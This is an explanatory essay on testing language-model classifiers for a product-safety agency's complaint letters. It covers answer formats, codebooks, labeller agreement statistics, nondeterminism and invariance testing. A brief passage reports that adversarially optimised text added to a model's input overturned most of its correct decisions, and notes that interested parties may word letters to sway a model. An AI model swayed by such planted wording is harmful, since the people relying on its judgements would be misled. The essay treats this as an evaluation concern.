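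Offering "Other" as an answer causes similar trouble, even in tasks without arithmetic. In *Lost in the Fallback*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested four small open models on sorting short texts into fifteen categories plus "Other". One model, Intern-Decision, correctly classified 329 of 500 questions when it could see every category. On those 329, it was right 97.9% of the time when the correct category was among the fifteen, but 23.1% of the time when the researchers removed it and "Other" became the right answer.

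The wording of the definition also mattered, even when the meaning stayed the same. Over all 500 questions, the model chose "Other" correctly 59.4% of the time when the definition named the categories "Other" covered, and 22.6% when it said "Other" covered everything except the fifteen listed.

Xie and colleagues got better results by having the model choose from all the categories and letting ordinary code decide which ones counted as "Other". The share of questions classified correctly both when their own category was offered and when it wasn't rose from 21.0% to 65.8%. However, when their own category was offered, the share of questions wrongly sent to "Other" also rose, from 1.4% to 22.8%. The change could be worthwhile for an agency only if people there read the questions sent to "Other".

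The option also needs a clear meaning. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses two different instructions, "If you are unsure, answer ABSTAIN" and "If none of the given choices is correct, answer ABSTAIN." Neither is exactly what the agency wants, because its third answer is for letters that don't contain enough information to decide, and a model can be quite sure that a letter doesn't. The only way to find out whether the option works is to include letters in the test that trained people could not settle either.

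### Answers that need working

A format that allows only the answer leaves a model no room to write out intermediate steps. *What Can't Jev Decide?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of this using logs in which a user joins and leaves projects, mixed with entries about other users. Jev made no mistakes when asked what had happened on a given day. When asked which projects the user belonged to at the end, after 16 changes, it was right 53% to 80% of the time, depending on the length of the log. Telling it to think step by step made no difference, since it has nowhere to write the steps.

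An ordinary model had the same problem when it answered in one pass. On logs with two or more changes, Qwen3.8-27B got 77% right that way and 96% when it wrote out its thinking first. Yang and colleagues then used 738 real decisions, such as sorting bank customers' messages or applying a policy. Jev got 97.5% right of those that Qwen could solve in one pass, but only 74% of the 92 that Qwen could not. The researchers had kept only the items that Qwen usually got right with thinking, which favours Qwen in the comparison. But all the open decision models they tested did worse on the second group, by 21 to 38 points.

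In the heater letter, one sentence about a browning plug settles the question, so a one-word answer should lose little. But if the agency asks whether a fault is still present, and the file has nine letters in which the shop replaces the plug, the smell comes back and a second heater arrives, the software can let the model write its working freely and apply the mask only to the final answer.

Code can also make the question easier. Jev got every log right, including those with 16 changes, once the researchers removed the other users' entries. They doubt that anyone could remove such entries by hand from a real log, but a database can do it easily if each entry has a customer number. Giving the model a summary is riskier. When Yang and colleagues added one that left out the latest change, Jev repeated the outdated state in 61% to 100% of the cases where that was an option, even though the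 log showed the change.

### A valid form with the wrong content

Constraining the form of a model's answer does not guarantee that the content is right. In *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop*, Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues (2026) worked with a rule that predicts when a self-driving system will stay in its lane. The rule was wrong about 27 of 198 simulated drives. They asked eight model variants to correct it within a fixed grammar of comparisons joined by "and" and "or", and all eight produced rules that matched every drive.

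Experts then checked whether each condition in the new rules had any basis in the system's stated operating limits. The rule from GPT-5 Instant followed the grammar perfectly but scored 0.7 out of 1 on this check, so about three in ten of its conditions were unjustified. A typical fault was changing "greater than 0" to "between 0 and 8" when nothing supported the 8. The extra limit looks cautious, and neither the grammar nor the 198 drives could show that it was unjustified.

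This was a small study of one rule. The researchers enforced the grammar through instructions and repeated attempts instead of a mask. Two DeepSeek variants broke the grammar, one by wrapping its rule in an extra pair of brackets. A mask would have prevented the brackets but accepted the 8, because it is a valid number. Similarly, "no" is a valid answer to every letter the agency receives, including the one about the browning plug.

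### Definitions, quotations and permissions

The agency can narrow the question by defining each option. "Yes" might cover any letter that describes a product doing something that could injure a person or start a fire, including near misses and faults the shop has since repaired. That settles two points the original question left open. *Can JEV Support Clinical Trial Criteria Assessment?* (2026) describes a similar set-up, in which each question comes with the clinical condition, a policy for assessing it and a description of every permitted label. However, an option's name sometimes influences the model's answer more than its definition does.

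It also helps to ask one question per call. An ordinary model that answers five questions in one reply writes the later answers with the earlier ones in its context, so a "yes" to whether the customer is angry could affect the answer about the hazard. Separate calls prevent this but cost more, because the model has to read the letter each time. Jev is an exception because, according to TypeSafe, it evaluates each question in isolation. Rajput and colleagues confirmed this with up to 128 unrelated questions in one call, which changed the average probability by less than 0.0006.

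TypeSafe also advises splitting any question that involves several factors into separate questions and combining the answers in code. *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence*, from techtrenches.dev, reports an engineer's test on 130 computer commands, in which splitting the question cut false alarms from 14.5% to 1.8%. The commands were hand-picked. Nobody tried the same split with another kind of model, so the gain may have little to do with Jev.

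The agency can tell the model to copy out the passage that supports a "yes", then have a program search the original letter for exactly those words. If they are not there, the program rejects the answer and passes the letter to a person. The search should ignore differences in spacing and line breaks, or it will reject accurate copies. The program should also require a quotation of more than a word or two, since a word like "heater" appears in almost any letter.

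This check catches invented evidence, but it doesn't show whether real evidence is relevant. For example, "I was shocked" may appear in the letter but refer to the price of a repair. A quotation can also leave out words that change its meaning, as when "caught fire" is taken from "nothing caught fire", so staff should see the whole sentence. A "no" has no passage to quote, because it means that the letter doesn't mention a hazard. The check is therefore better at reducing false alarms, which waste inspectors' time, than at finding hazards the model missed.

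Typed decision models can't supply quotations because they don't write text. Code could instead number the sentences of the letter and offer the numbers as options, along with "none". Jev accepts up to 255 options per question, which is enough for most letters. The chosen sentence would always come from the letter, although the model could still pick the wrong one.

Finally, the agency can give the model no power to act on its own answer. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* describes this arrangement in Jev, where the developer's code decides what to do with each probability. The agency's model would fill in one field and could not close a complaint, write to a customer or change the recall register. People with an interest in the outcome may word the input to sway the model, but they could change only that field.

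But if code always follows the field, the model's answer still determines what happens to the letter. A "no" leaves the heater letter in the ordinary queue, even though the model didn't send it there. To limit the harm, the agency has to change what its code does with a "no", for example by setting a deadline for a person to read every letter in that queue.

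## What counts as a right answer?

To find out how often the model is wrong, the agency needs letters for which it already knows the right answer. Researchers call these answers reference labels and usually get them from trained people who have read the same texts. But those people can't label a letter correctly until somebody has decided what counts as a hazard.

Suppose 40 out of 1,000 letters describe a danger that is still present, and another 20 describe near misses or faults the shop has since repaired. A model flags exactly the 40. If "hazard" means a present danger, all its answers are right. If near misses and repaired faults count too, the model has missed 20 of 60 hazards, so its sensitivity (the share of true cases it flags) is 67%. Readers therefore need to know the definition to interpret an accuracy figure.

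### A codebook for "hazard"

Social scientists call the concept behind a question its construct, to distinguish it from the question's wording. A codebook turns the construct into rules for choosing a label, with examples. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) includes a codebook for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. The goal scores 1 if the student adds which tutorial it is and plans to read "all the materials", and 2 if she specifies all five assigned articles. Because the examples are versions of the same goal, a labeller can see which detail raises the score. In a pilot, four annotators with PhD-level expertise reached agreement above 0.85.

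The agency's codebook could start from the definition of "yes" already in its prompt, but the borderline cases need most of the work:

| What the customer writes | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The plug turns brown and smells after an hour | Yes | Overheating could start a fire, even though none has started |
| The kettle gave my son a shock, but the shop replaced it | Yes | Other customers may own the same model |
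| I burned my finger on the grill plate | No | A grill plate gets hot by design, and she describes no fault |
| I was shocked by the price of the repair | No | The word is there but the danger isn't |
| The heater isn't right | Cannot tell | It could be overheating or just noisy |

The model should get the same codebook as the labellers, or the test will partly measure the difference between two sets of instructions. Officials who asked a model about humanities grants left their central term undefined, so there was nothing to test its answers against. Fang and colleagues advise deciding in advance how much agreement is enough for the intended use, and keeping the test texts out of the prompt. The five examples above can therefore go into the prompt or the test, but not both.

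### Criteria that change as people read

Nobody can write the whole codebook in advance, though, because people need criteria to grade a model's outputs but discover those criteria by grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave an early description of this problem in *Who Validates the Validators?* and named it criteria drift.

EvalGen helps developers check what a prompt produces. A model suggests criteria, which the developer can edit, and then writes several candidate checks for each, either as Python code or as a prompt for a grading model. Meanwhile, the developer marks sample outputs good or bad, and EvalGen selects the checks that best match those marks. When nine practitioners tried it on a task adapted from a real product, even those who graded outputs before writing any criteria kept refining the criteria as they graded more, and went back to change earlier grades.

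Nine people and one task are too few to show how common this is, but it would be surprising if it didn't happen at the agency too. A labeller who has done thirty letters may then read one about flaking paint on a cot and realise that nobody has thought about poisoning. Once she adds a rule for it, some of her first thirty labels may be wrong.

The agency can handle most of this by labelling in two rounds. In the first, staff read a few hundred letters, argue about them and rewrite the codebook. Then they freeze the codebook and label new letters, which become the test set. If they tested the model on the first-round letters, it would probably look better than it is, because staff wrote the rules while reading those letters.

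For subjective tasks, *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) defines a text's true label as the one that the chosen adjudication procedure would give it, not as a fact that could be verified independently. If the agency accepts this definition, a new edition of the codebook changes some of the right answers, so the agency should mark every set of labels with the number of the edition used to produce it.

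### How much labellers agree

Two people who follow a clear codebook should mostly choose the same labels. The percentage of letters on which they agree is a poor measure of this when one answer is rare. Here are two invented samples of 100 letters, one from the ordinary post and one that the agency has filled up with likely hazards:

| | Ordinary post | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|
| Both labellers say "yes" | 2 | 46 |
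| Only labeller A says "yes" | 4 | 4 |
| Only labeller B says "yes" | 4 | 4 |
| Both say "no" | 90 | 46 |
| Raw agreement | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 88.7% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.29 | 0.84 |

Between them, the labellers flagged ten letters in the ordinary post, but they agreed on flagging only two. A program that answered "no" to everything would agree with A on 94 letters, more than B does.

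Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both labellers kept their own share of "yes" answers but assigned them at random. Each flags 6% of the ordinary post, so $p_e$ is $0.06^2 + 0.94^2$, or 0.887, and kappa is 0.29. Kappa is 1 for full agreement and 0 for chance agreement. The program that always answers "no" would also get 0.

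No single value of kappa is good enough for every task. Kappa changes with how common hazards are, and in the ordinary post above it depends on ten letters. Fang and colleagues recommend balancing the labels in a test set so that one category doesn't dominate, although the agency would then have to adjust its results before applying them to the ordinary post. When there are more than two labellers or some labels are missing, researchers often use Krippendorff's alpha, which makes a similar correction for chance.

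High agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right. If both labellers overlooked the rule about repaired faults, their kappa could be 1 even though they mislabelled every letter the rule applied to.

### Mistakes and open questions

When labellers disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, such as missing the last page of a letter, but sometimes both answers are defensible. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* distinguishes two causes of this: ambiguity, where the text gives too little context, and vagueness, where the concept is poorly defined. Suppose labellers are deciding whether a customer's letter reports a hazard. "That heater nearly finished me off" is ambiguous, because the customer may have had an electric shock or may have been exhausted by carrying the heater upstairs. A letter saying that a toaster trips the fuse every morning is clear, but "hazard"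 is too vague to settle whether a fault counts when the fuse contains it.

The agency should correct the label if somebody made a mistake, use "cannot tell" for the ambiguous letter, and add a rule to the codebook for the toaster. To find out which problem it has, it can ask both labellers to reread the letter and point to the sentence and the rule they relied on. If it takes a majority vote instead, a two-to-one split becomes a plain "no", and the model loses a point for agreeing with the third labeller.

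*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) examines how badly this affects the choice of a model to act as a judge. The usual method is forced choice, where each rater must pick one answer. The paper proposes response sets instead, where raters mark every answer they consider reasonable.

Suppose 900 letters have one right answer and another 100 could reasonably get either "yes" or "no". People who have to choose say "no" to those 100. Model A gets 880 of the clear letters right and says "yes" to all the open ones. Model B gets 850 of the clear letters right and says "no" to all the open ones. Scoring against the forced choices gives A 880 points and B 950. Scoring against response sets, which accept either answer for the open letters, gives A 980 and B 950, which ranks the better model first.

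In the paper's tests of 9 commercial models on 11 rating tasks, judges chosen by forced choice performed, in the worst case, 31% worse than those chosen with response sets. The response-set method assumes that people mark two answers because they find both defensible, not because they are tired or avoiding a decision. Response sets help the agency choose a model, but each letter still has to go into one queue. If either answer is defensible, somebody has to decide as a matter of policy whether an inspector sees the letter.

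### When a model can replace a labeller

Even with a good codebook, people won't all agree, so it is unfair to expect a model to agree with everyone. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, ask instead whether the model matches a group of labellers as well as one of its own members does. The test works like this:

1. At least three people and the model label the same 50 to 100 texts.
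2. The researcher leaves out one person and calculates, for each text, how many of the others agree with the model and how many agree with the person left out.
3. She then counts the share of texts on which the model does at least as well as the person, $\rho^f$, and the share on which the person does at least as well as the model, $\rho^h$. Ties count towards both.
4. A statistical test checks whether $\rho^f > \rho^h - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the greater cost of human work.
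5. She repeats this for each person, with a correction for running several tests. If the model wins against at least half of the people, it passes.

Suppose A labels a letter "no", while B, C and the model label it "yes". With A left out, the model agrees with both B and C, and A agrees with neither, so the model does better than A. With B left out, the model and B each agree with C but not with A, so they tie.

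Calderon and colleagues tried this on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o, and four ways of prompting. At least one model passed with some prompt on nine of the ten datasets. Calderon and colleagues assume that the labellers' collective answers can be used as the truth, so if the whole staff misread the rule on repaired faults, a model that read it correctly would be at a disadvantage.

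The basic version is also risky for rare events. If 100 letters include six that contain hazards, and three labellers agree on every letter, a program that always answers "no" ties with each labeller on 94 letters and loses on six. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.15, it passes easily, although it has found no hazards. Calderon and colleagues suggest a modification for unbalanced labels, which the agency would certainly need.

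*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by measuring agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. The test also works when different people have labelled different texts, which is common when many people label a few texts each. The software repeatedly draws a random sample of texts and, for each text, a panel of human labels, usually three. It replaces one label in each panel with the model's and compares agreement before and after. The model passes if agreement reliably falls by no more than a small margin. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth, so if human agreement is 0.60, disagreement may rise from 0.40 to 0.44, which lowers agreement to 0.56. In the example with six hazards, a model that always answered "no" would fail because it would cut agreement from 1 to about 0.48.

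The test covered 201 pairings of 18 models with 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The models passed in 71 pairings, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Whether a model passed depended most on the task, so an agency can't rely on a model having passed on a different task. About 100 texts were often enough for the test.

Omar and colleagues recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there may be no shared judgement for the model to preserve. They also warn that a model can pass even when its labels differ from those of a minority of the labellers. If the two staff members who used to repair appliances see dangers that the other ten miss, a model whose labels match those of the ten could still pass.

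### Doubtful labels, or none

Sometimes the agency wants a total, such as the number of letters a month that report a hazard, rather than a verdict on each letter. The usual corrections for a model's errors treat a sample of human labels as correct. Chew and Williams deal with the more realistic case in which ordinary staff label the sample and an expert reviews only some of their labels.

In their method, software first predicts the expert's label for each letter in the sample, using the staff labels, the model's score and anything else known about the letter. It then corrects the prediction wherever the expert has actually looked:

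$$\hat{m}_i = \hat{\mu}_i + \frac{V_i}{\rho_i}\,(a_i - \hat{\mu}_i)$$

Here $\hat{\mu}_i$ is the prediction and $a_i$ is the expert's label, which is 1 for a hazard and 0 for none. $V_i$ is 1 if the expert reviewed the letter and 0 if not, and $\rho_i$ is the probability that she would review it.

Suppose two members of staff have both answered "no" to 900 letters, and the software predicts a 3% chance for each letter that the expert would disagree, which implies 27 hazards in total. The expert reviews a random 90 of these letters and finds 2 hazards, 0.7 fewer than the predicted 2.7. Scaled up to all 900 letters, the shortfall is 7, so the corrected total is 20. A second correction of the same kind extends the result from the sample to all the agency's letters.

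In tests on simulated data and on Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using the expert's labels alone, provided the staff labels held some useful information. The method works even if the staff are biased and share the same mistakes. But the expert's label must be right by definition, and the letters for review must be drawn at random with known probabilities. Every kind of letter needs some chance of review, because bias and shared mistakes would go undetected if the expert saw only the letters on which staff disagreed.

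Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, go further and use no reference labels. They need three or more imperfect sets of labels, for instance from three different models. It sounds impossible to learn how accurate the models are without knowing any right answers, but a simplified case shows how it can work. Suppose each model is as accurate on hazards as on other letters, and the models make their mistakes independently. Two models agree if both are right or both are wrong. If $a_1$ and $a_2$ are their accuracies and $P_{12}$ is the share of letters on which they agree, then:

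$$P_{12} = a_1 a_2 + (1-a_1)(1-a_2), \quad\text{so}\quad 2P_{12} - 1 = (2a_1 - 1)(2a_2 - 1)$$

Three models give three such equations, which is enough to solve for three accuracies:

$$(2a_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2P_{12}-1)(2P_{13}-1)}{2P_{23}-1}$$

If the first two models agree on 74% of letters, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, then their accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, as long as each is right more often than wrong. Egami and Shin's method is more general and lets the error rates vary from text to text.

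The method depends on the models making errors independently. Three copies of one model would agree on every letter, and the formula would put their accuracy at 100%. Egami and Shin relax this condition by allowing the models to share a source of error, such as long or badly written letters, if the analysis includes measurements of it. They recommend using models from different families and choosing prompts at random. With more than three models, a statistical test can detect some violations of the condition. But if every model applies the everyday sense of "hazard" and ignores the agency's rule on repaired faults, the method would probably estimate the number of everyday hazards. The agency could use the method to check its labels, but it still needs people to decide what the word should cover.

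### The ordinary meaning of legal words

In law, the question may be what a word means in everyday use. American courts often give an undefined word in a contract or statute its ordinary meaning, and some judges have begun asking language models what that is. *Judges Shouldn't Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) describes two cases in which Judge Kevin Newsom, of a federal appeals court, did so. The first concerned whether "landscaping" in an insurance contract covers installing an in-ground trampoline, and the second whether robbers who threaten people at gunpoint have "physically restrained" them.

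The legal scholars Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman call this practice generative interpretation. Its supporters argue that models are trained on enormous amounts of contemporary writing, that an automated process can be more objective than a fallible judge, and that the practice is cheap. The alternatives do have faults, since a dictionary defines a word without the context of the case, and searching a large collection of texts for how people use the word takes time and skill.

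Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, reply that supporters haven't shown that the method is reliable, or even that it measures meaning. They examined the supporters' own examples and found the results brittle and often arbitrary. If a small change to the prompt reverses the answer, they say, the method is like a survey of one person by an interviewer who makes up the questions. But even if the answer were perfectly stable, we would still need a reason to treat it as evidence of how people use the word.

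Curl and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it does. After a model has learned from ordinary text, developers train it further on examples from a small, unrepresentative group of people, and increasingly from other models. Curl and colleagues attribute ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" to this further training, because many of the workers who produced the examples were in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English.

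As with "hazard", the argument can't go far until somebody defines a right answer. If ordinary meaning is how a particular community uses a word, the reference labels should come from surveying a sample of that community, and a version of Calderon and colleagues' test could compare the model with individual speakers. A plausible answer in a real case doesn't replace that comparison. The survey might also find that 60% of people would call the trampoline landscaping and 40% wouldn't. That split is useful for a court to know, but a one-word answer hides it, and the model's probabilities needn't match it. If the right answer is instead what the two parties to the contract intended, neither the survey nor the model can settle it alone.

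A good result in such a test would weaken the complaint about training, but it wouldn't answer Curl and colleagues' other objection, that a private company controls the model, can change it at any time, and may have an interest in the case. They compare this to a judge's clerk taking instructions from OpenAI. Their examples, such as an instruction in xAI's Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk, show that companies can steer a model's answers, but not that anyone has done so on the meaning of a word in a lawsuit. Judges disagree about relying on such models. In *Ross v. United States*, the District of Columbia's highest court rejected ChatGPT as a reliable guide to common knowledge, while a concurring judge was optimistic about courts using AI and a dissenting judge cited ChatGPT's answers to support his view.

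A Polish study did compare a model's judgements with people's, but on marking an exam rather than on the meaning of words. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) gave three models the 2025 exam for joining Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which decides disputes over public contracts. One part has 50 multiple-choice questions, and in another candidates have two hours to write a legal analysis of a case. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish model, did well enough on the multiple-choice part, but none passed the written one. The official committee and a language model with a reference answer both marked their work, and the model's marks often differed from the committee's.

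This was one exam with models that are now old, so it is weak evidence of how well a current model would mark. The difference between the two parts is probably more lasting. Each multiple-choice question has one valid answer out of three, and checking it requires no judgement, but a written analysis can be good in several ways, and a single reference answer shows only one of them. The committee's marks are also one group's judgement, so a second committee would have had to mark the same papers to show how much of the divergence was the model's fault.

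## Does the answer change only when it should?

With reference labels, the agency can calculate what share of letters a model gets right. It also needs to know when the model's answers change. The answer should stay the same if staff send the same letter twice, correct the customer's spelling, or list "no" before "yes". It should change if they edit the letter so that a charger melts instead of arriving in the wrong colour.

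A model can fail any of these tests and still have a high average accuracy. Suppose it answers 20 letters in 1,000 at random and gets the rest right. It will score about 99% on every run, but each time it will give wrong answers to a different group of about ten customers.

Changes in individual answers can also cancel out in the total score. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3.5-4B, a small open model, 30 confidentiality agreements and 17 statements about each. The model had to classify each statement as supported by the agreement, contradicted by it or not mentioned in it. When the researchers put one statement in each request instead of all 17, the number of right answers fell only from 399 to 395 out of 510. But 87 answers changed: 34 from wrong to right, 38 from right to wrong, and 15 from one wrong answer to another.

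A model may also keep an answer that it should change. A model that answers "yes" to every letter mentioning a shock would be right about most of them, because most customers who mention a shock have had an electric shock, and wrong only about the few who were shocked by the price.

### Sending the same letter twice

A temperature of zero removes the random draw, but the scores can still vary slightly between runs. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round off the rest, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. In ordinary computer arithmetic, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes to 0, because rounding removes the 0.1 in the first addition, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes to 0.1.

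*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argues that the variation in a model's results for the same input comes from other people's requests. A provider's server processes several requests together as a batch, and the software may split up its additions differently for small and large batches. The agency's letter can therefore get slightly different scores at a busy moment and a quiet one. People often attribute the variation to the chips, which run many calculations in parallel and might add up the results in whatever order they finish. The paper argues that this explanation is mostly wrong, because the same multiplication on the same chip gives exactly the same result every time, and when a model produces text, no step normally depends on which calculation finishes first.

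To see how much this matters, the company gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The company then rewrote the calculations so that the order of addition no longer depended on the size of the batch, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a test with a smaller model, this fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

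Rounding is much less likely to change a one-word answer than a long text. It can turn a "yes" into a "no" only if their scores are almost equal, whereas a text of 1,000 tokens has many places where two words nearly tie. A model that writes out its working before it answers has the same problem, because the working is a long text. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that tiny rounding differences in the early tokens can lead to a different chain of reasoning, and that the number and type of chips affect the output, as does the batch size. The agency could apply the fix to a model that it runs itself, but with a provider's model it can only measure how often the answers change.

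Zhang and colleagues measured this by sending their 30 agreements again without changing anything. They also sent them once with the 17 statements in a different order. The table shows how many of the 510 labels changed each time:

| Model | Identical rerun | Statements reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0 | 83 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0 | 51 |
| Jev | 4 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 14 | 30 |
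| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28 | 44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33 | 37 |

Jev, the typed decision model, changed only 4 labels on the rerun. At the same rate, a rerun of the agency's 10,000 letters would change about 80 answers, although most letters are probably easier to judge than a contract clause. The same 4 labels changed when the statements were in a different order, which suggests that they were borderline. Each model had only one rerun and one reordering, so small differences between models mean little.

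The two Qwen models gave identical answers on every repeat. They ran at temperature zero on local hardware, one request at a time, so the batch size never varied. But reordering the statements changed more labels for these two than for any other model. An agency that tested only repeats would have picked them, even though they were the most sensitive to an ordering that shouldn't matter.

### Changes that shouldn't matter

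An invariance test changes something irrelevant and checks whether the answer stays the same. It needs no reference labels, because staff only compare two answers, so the agency can run it on thousands of letters. They should compare the result with a rerun on identical input. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed 30 labels when the statements were moved, but also changed 16 when the input was identical.

Order can also make a model less accurate. In another part of their study, Zhang and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to label all 17 statements but scored only one, which came first or last in the reply. Moving it from first to last changed 14 of 90 answers, 12 of them from right to wrong. The 90 answers came from three runs on each of only 30 statements, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

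The names of the options can also affect a model's answer, even when each option has a written definition. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* with 1,200 two-option questions about invoices, security alerts, customer-service conversations and the logs of AI agents. For some of the logs, "no" meant "No human attention is warranted" and "yes" meant "A human should inspect this run." The researchers then swapped the two names without changing the definitions or anything else. A model that follows the definitions should pick the same definition as before, and so return the other name.

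Swapping the names "yes" and "no" between definitions led Jev to pick a different definition in 32.5% of cases. When the names were "0" and "1", the same swap changed only 2.1% of its decisions, and rerunning 300 questions with nothing altered changed at most 1.3%. Most of the effect must therefore come from the ordinary meanings of "yes" and "no".

Sun and colleagues also measured how well Jev's probabilities ranked true cases above non-cases, using AUC (area under the curve). Each true case is paired with each non-case, and AUC is the share of pairs in which the true case has the higher probability, with ties counting as half. Suppose three letters that report hazards get probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two that report no hazards get 0.6 and 0.2. The letter reporting a hazard has the higher probability in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A perfect ranking has an AUC of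 1, and random probabilities give about 0.5.

Swapping the names lowered Jev's AUC from 0.815 to 0.581, not far above chance. Every answer was still one of the permitted options, so a format check would not have caught the problem. Choosing a different cut-off wouldn't help much, because AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off. The AUC of Laya, an open decision model, fell from 0.938 to 0.232, which means that after the swap it ranked most of the pairs the wrong way round.

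The test is somewhat artificial, because nobody would deliberately give the name "yes" to the definition of a harmless letter. But somebody could create the same mismatch by accident, for example by rewording the question as "Is this product safe?" and leaving the old definitions in place. The result also matters because the agency's "yes" includes faults that the shop has already repaired, and a model that relies more on the name than on the definition may leave those out.

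Neutral names are an easy remedy to try, since code can translate them back for staff. They did not reduce Jev's accuracy. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true cases and on non-cases) was 71.5% with neutral names before any swap, and 71.1% with "yes" and "no" or "true" and "false". Random strings such as "xg6a6" worked as well. But when questions had three or more options, replacing the option names with letters of the alphabet cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. The agency should therefore test the new names on labelled letters before it adopts them.

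Few researchers run such tests. Of the 27 papers in Tang and Zheng's review that evaluated a model, only one tested option names. The review also cites an experiment that added text to Jev's input without changing the right answer. A neutral addition overturned 2.2% of the decisions that Jev had got right, but additions optimised to mislead it overturned 61.4%. The larger figure would matter to the agency mainly if someone had a stake in the outcome and could try many versions of a letter. The format of the question can also matter. In another experiment in the review, having Jev score answers on a scale instead of choosing from a list changed its accuracy on graded criteria by up to 10.5 percentage points.

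### Changes that should matter

In February 2026, a question spread on social media about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Most language models recommended walking, although the car has to be there.

A model that recommends driving to a nearby car wash may have taken into account that the car needs to be there, or it may simply favour driving. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk* that the answer to this question doesn't show which. A second question, in which the person is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, can separate the two explanations. A model that took account of the car should now answer "walk", while one that favours driving will still answer "drive".

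They built 100 pairs like this. In one version, an unstated constraint rules out the obvious choice, and in the other, a small edit removes the constraint. One pair just changes "couch" to "lamp", which a person can carry. Five people judged each version, and a pair stayed in the test only if at least four agreed on the right action for each version and the edit reversed that action. Ten models then answered every version seven times.

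Let $p_A$ be how often a model chooses the action that the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and $p_R$ how often it still chooses that action once the constraint is gone. The paired score, which the paper calls selectivity, is the difference:

$$S = p_A - p_R$$

A model that always answers "drive" has a perfect $p_A$ of 1, but its $p_R$ is also 1, so $S$ is 0. Here are five of the ten models, with the human judges for comparison (the differences come from unrounded figures):

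| | Constraint applies ($p_A$) | Constraint removed ($p_R$) | Selectivity ($S$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human judges | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 came first of the ten models on questions where the constraint applied, but fourth on the paired score. DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second, and GPT-5.4 fell from seventh to ninth. All ten models applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one, so a test with only constrained questions overstated how well they all did. The human figures are somewhat inflated, because the same judgements were used to choose which pairs stayed in the test.

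Li and colleagues also varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres for seven open models. In every model, the preference for walking weakened gradually as the distance grew, just as it did for a trip to a coffee shop. The need to bring the car made driving more likely by a roughly constant amount but didn't determine the answer. GPT-OSS-120B usually answered correctly, but it had only a weak preference for walking even when the coffee shop was 10 metres away. An angry tone in the agency's letters might similarly make a "yes" more likely whatever the fault, so the test should include calm and angry versions of the same complaint.

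Some apparent improvements also disappeared under paired scoring. On an earlier set of 500 prompts, which were not closely matched pairs, telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first raised the share of prompts it got right all ten times from 65.8% to 74.8%. On the 100 pairs, the same instruction raised $p_A$ by only 0.004 and $p_R$ by 0.049, so the model became slightly less selective. The two sets also differ in format and scoring, which may explain part of the contrast.

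The gain for Llama 4 Scout on the earlier set was even more misleading, because its overall score rose only through better results on prompts without a constraint. On prompts with a constraint, which the instruction was meant to help with, its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 57.0%. The researchers also tried three instructions on four models with the 100 pairs, and only one of the twelve combinations produced a statistically reliable gain, of 0.04. They tested one wording of each instruction, so a better wording may exist. An agency that finds a promising one should test it on both prompts in each pair.

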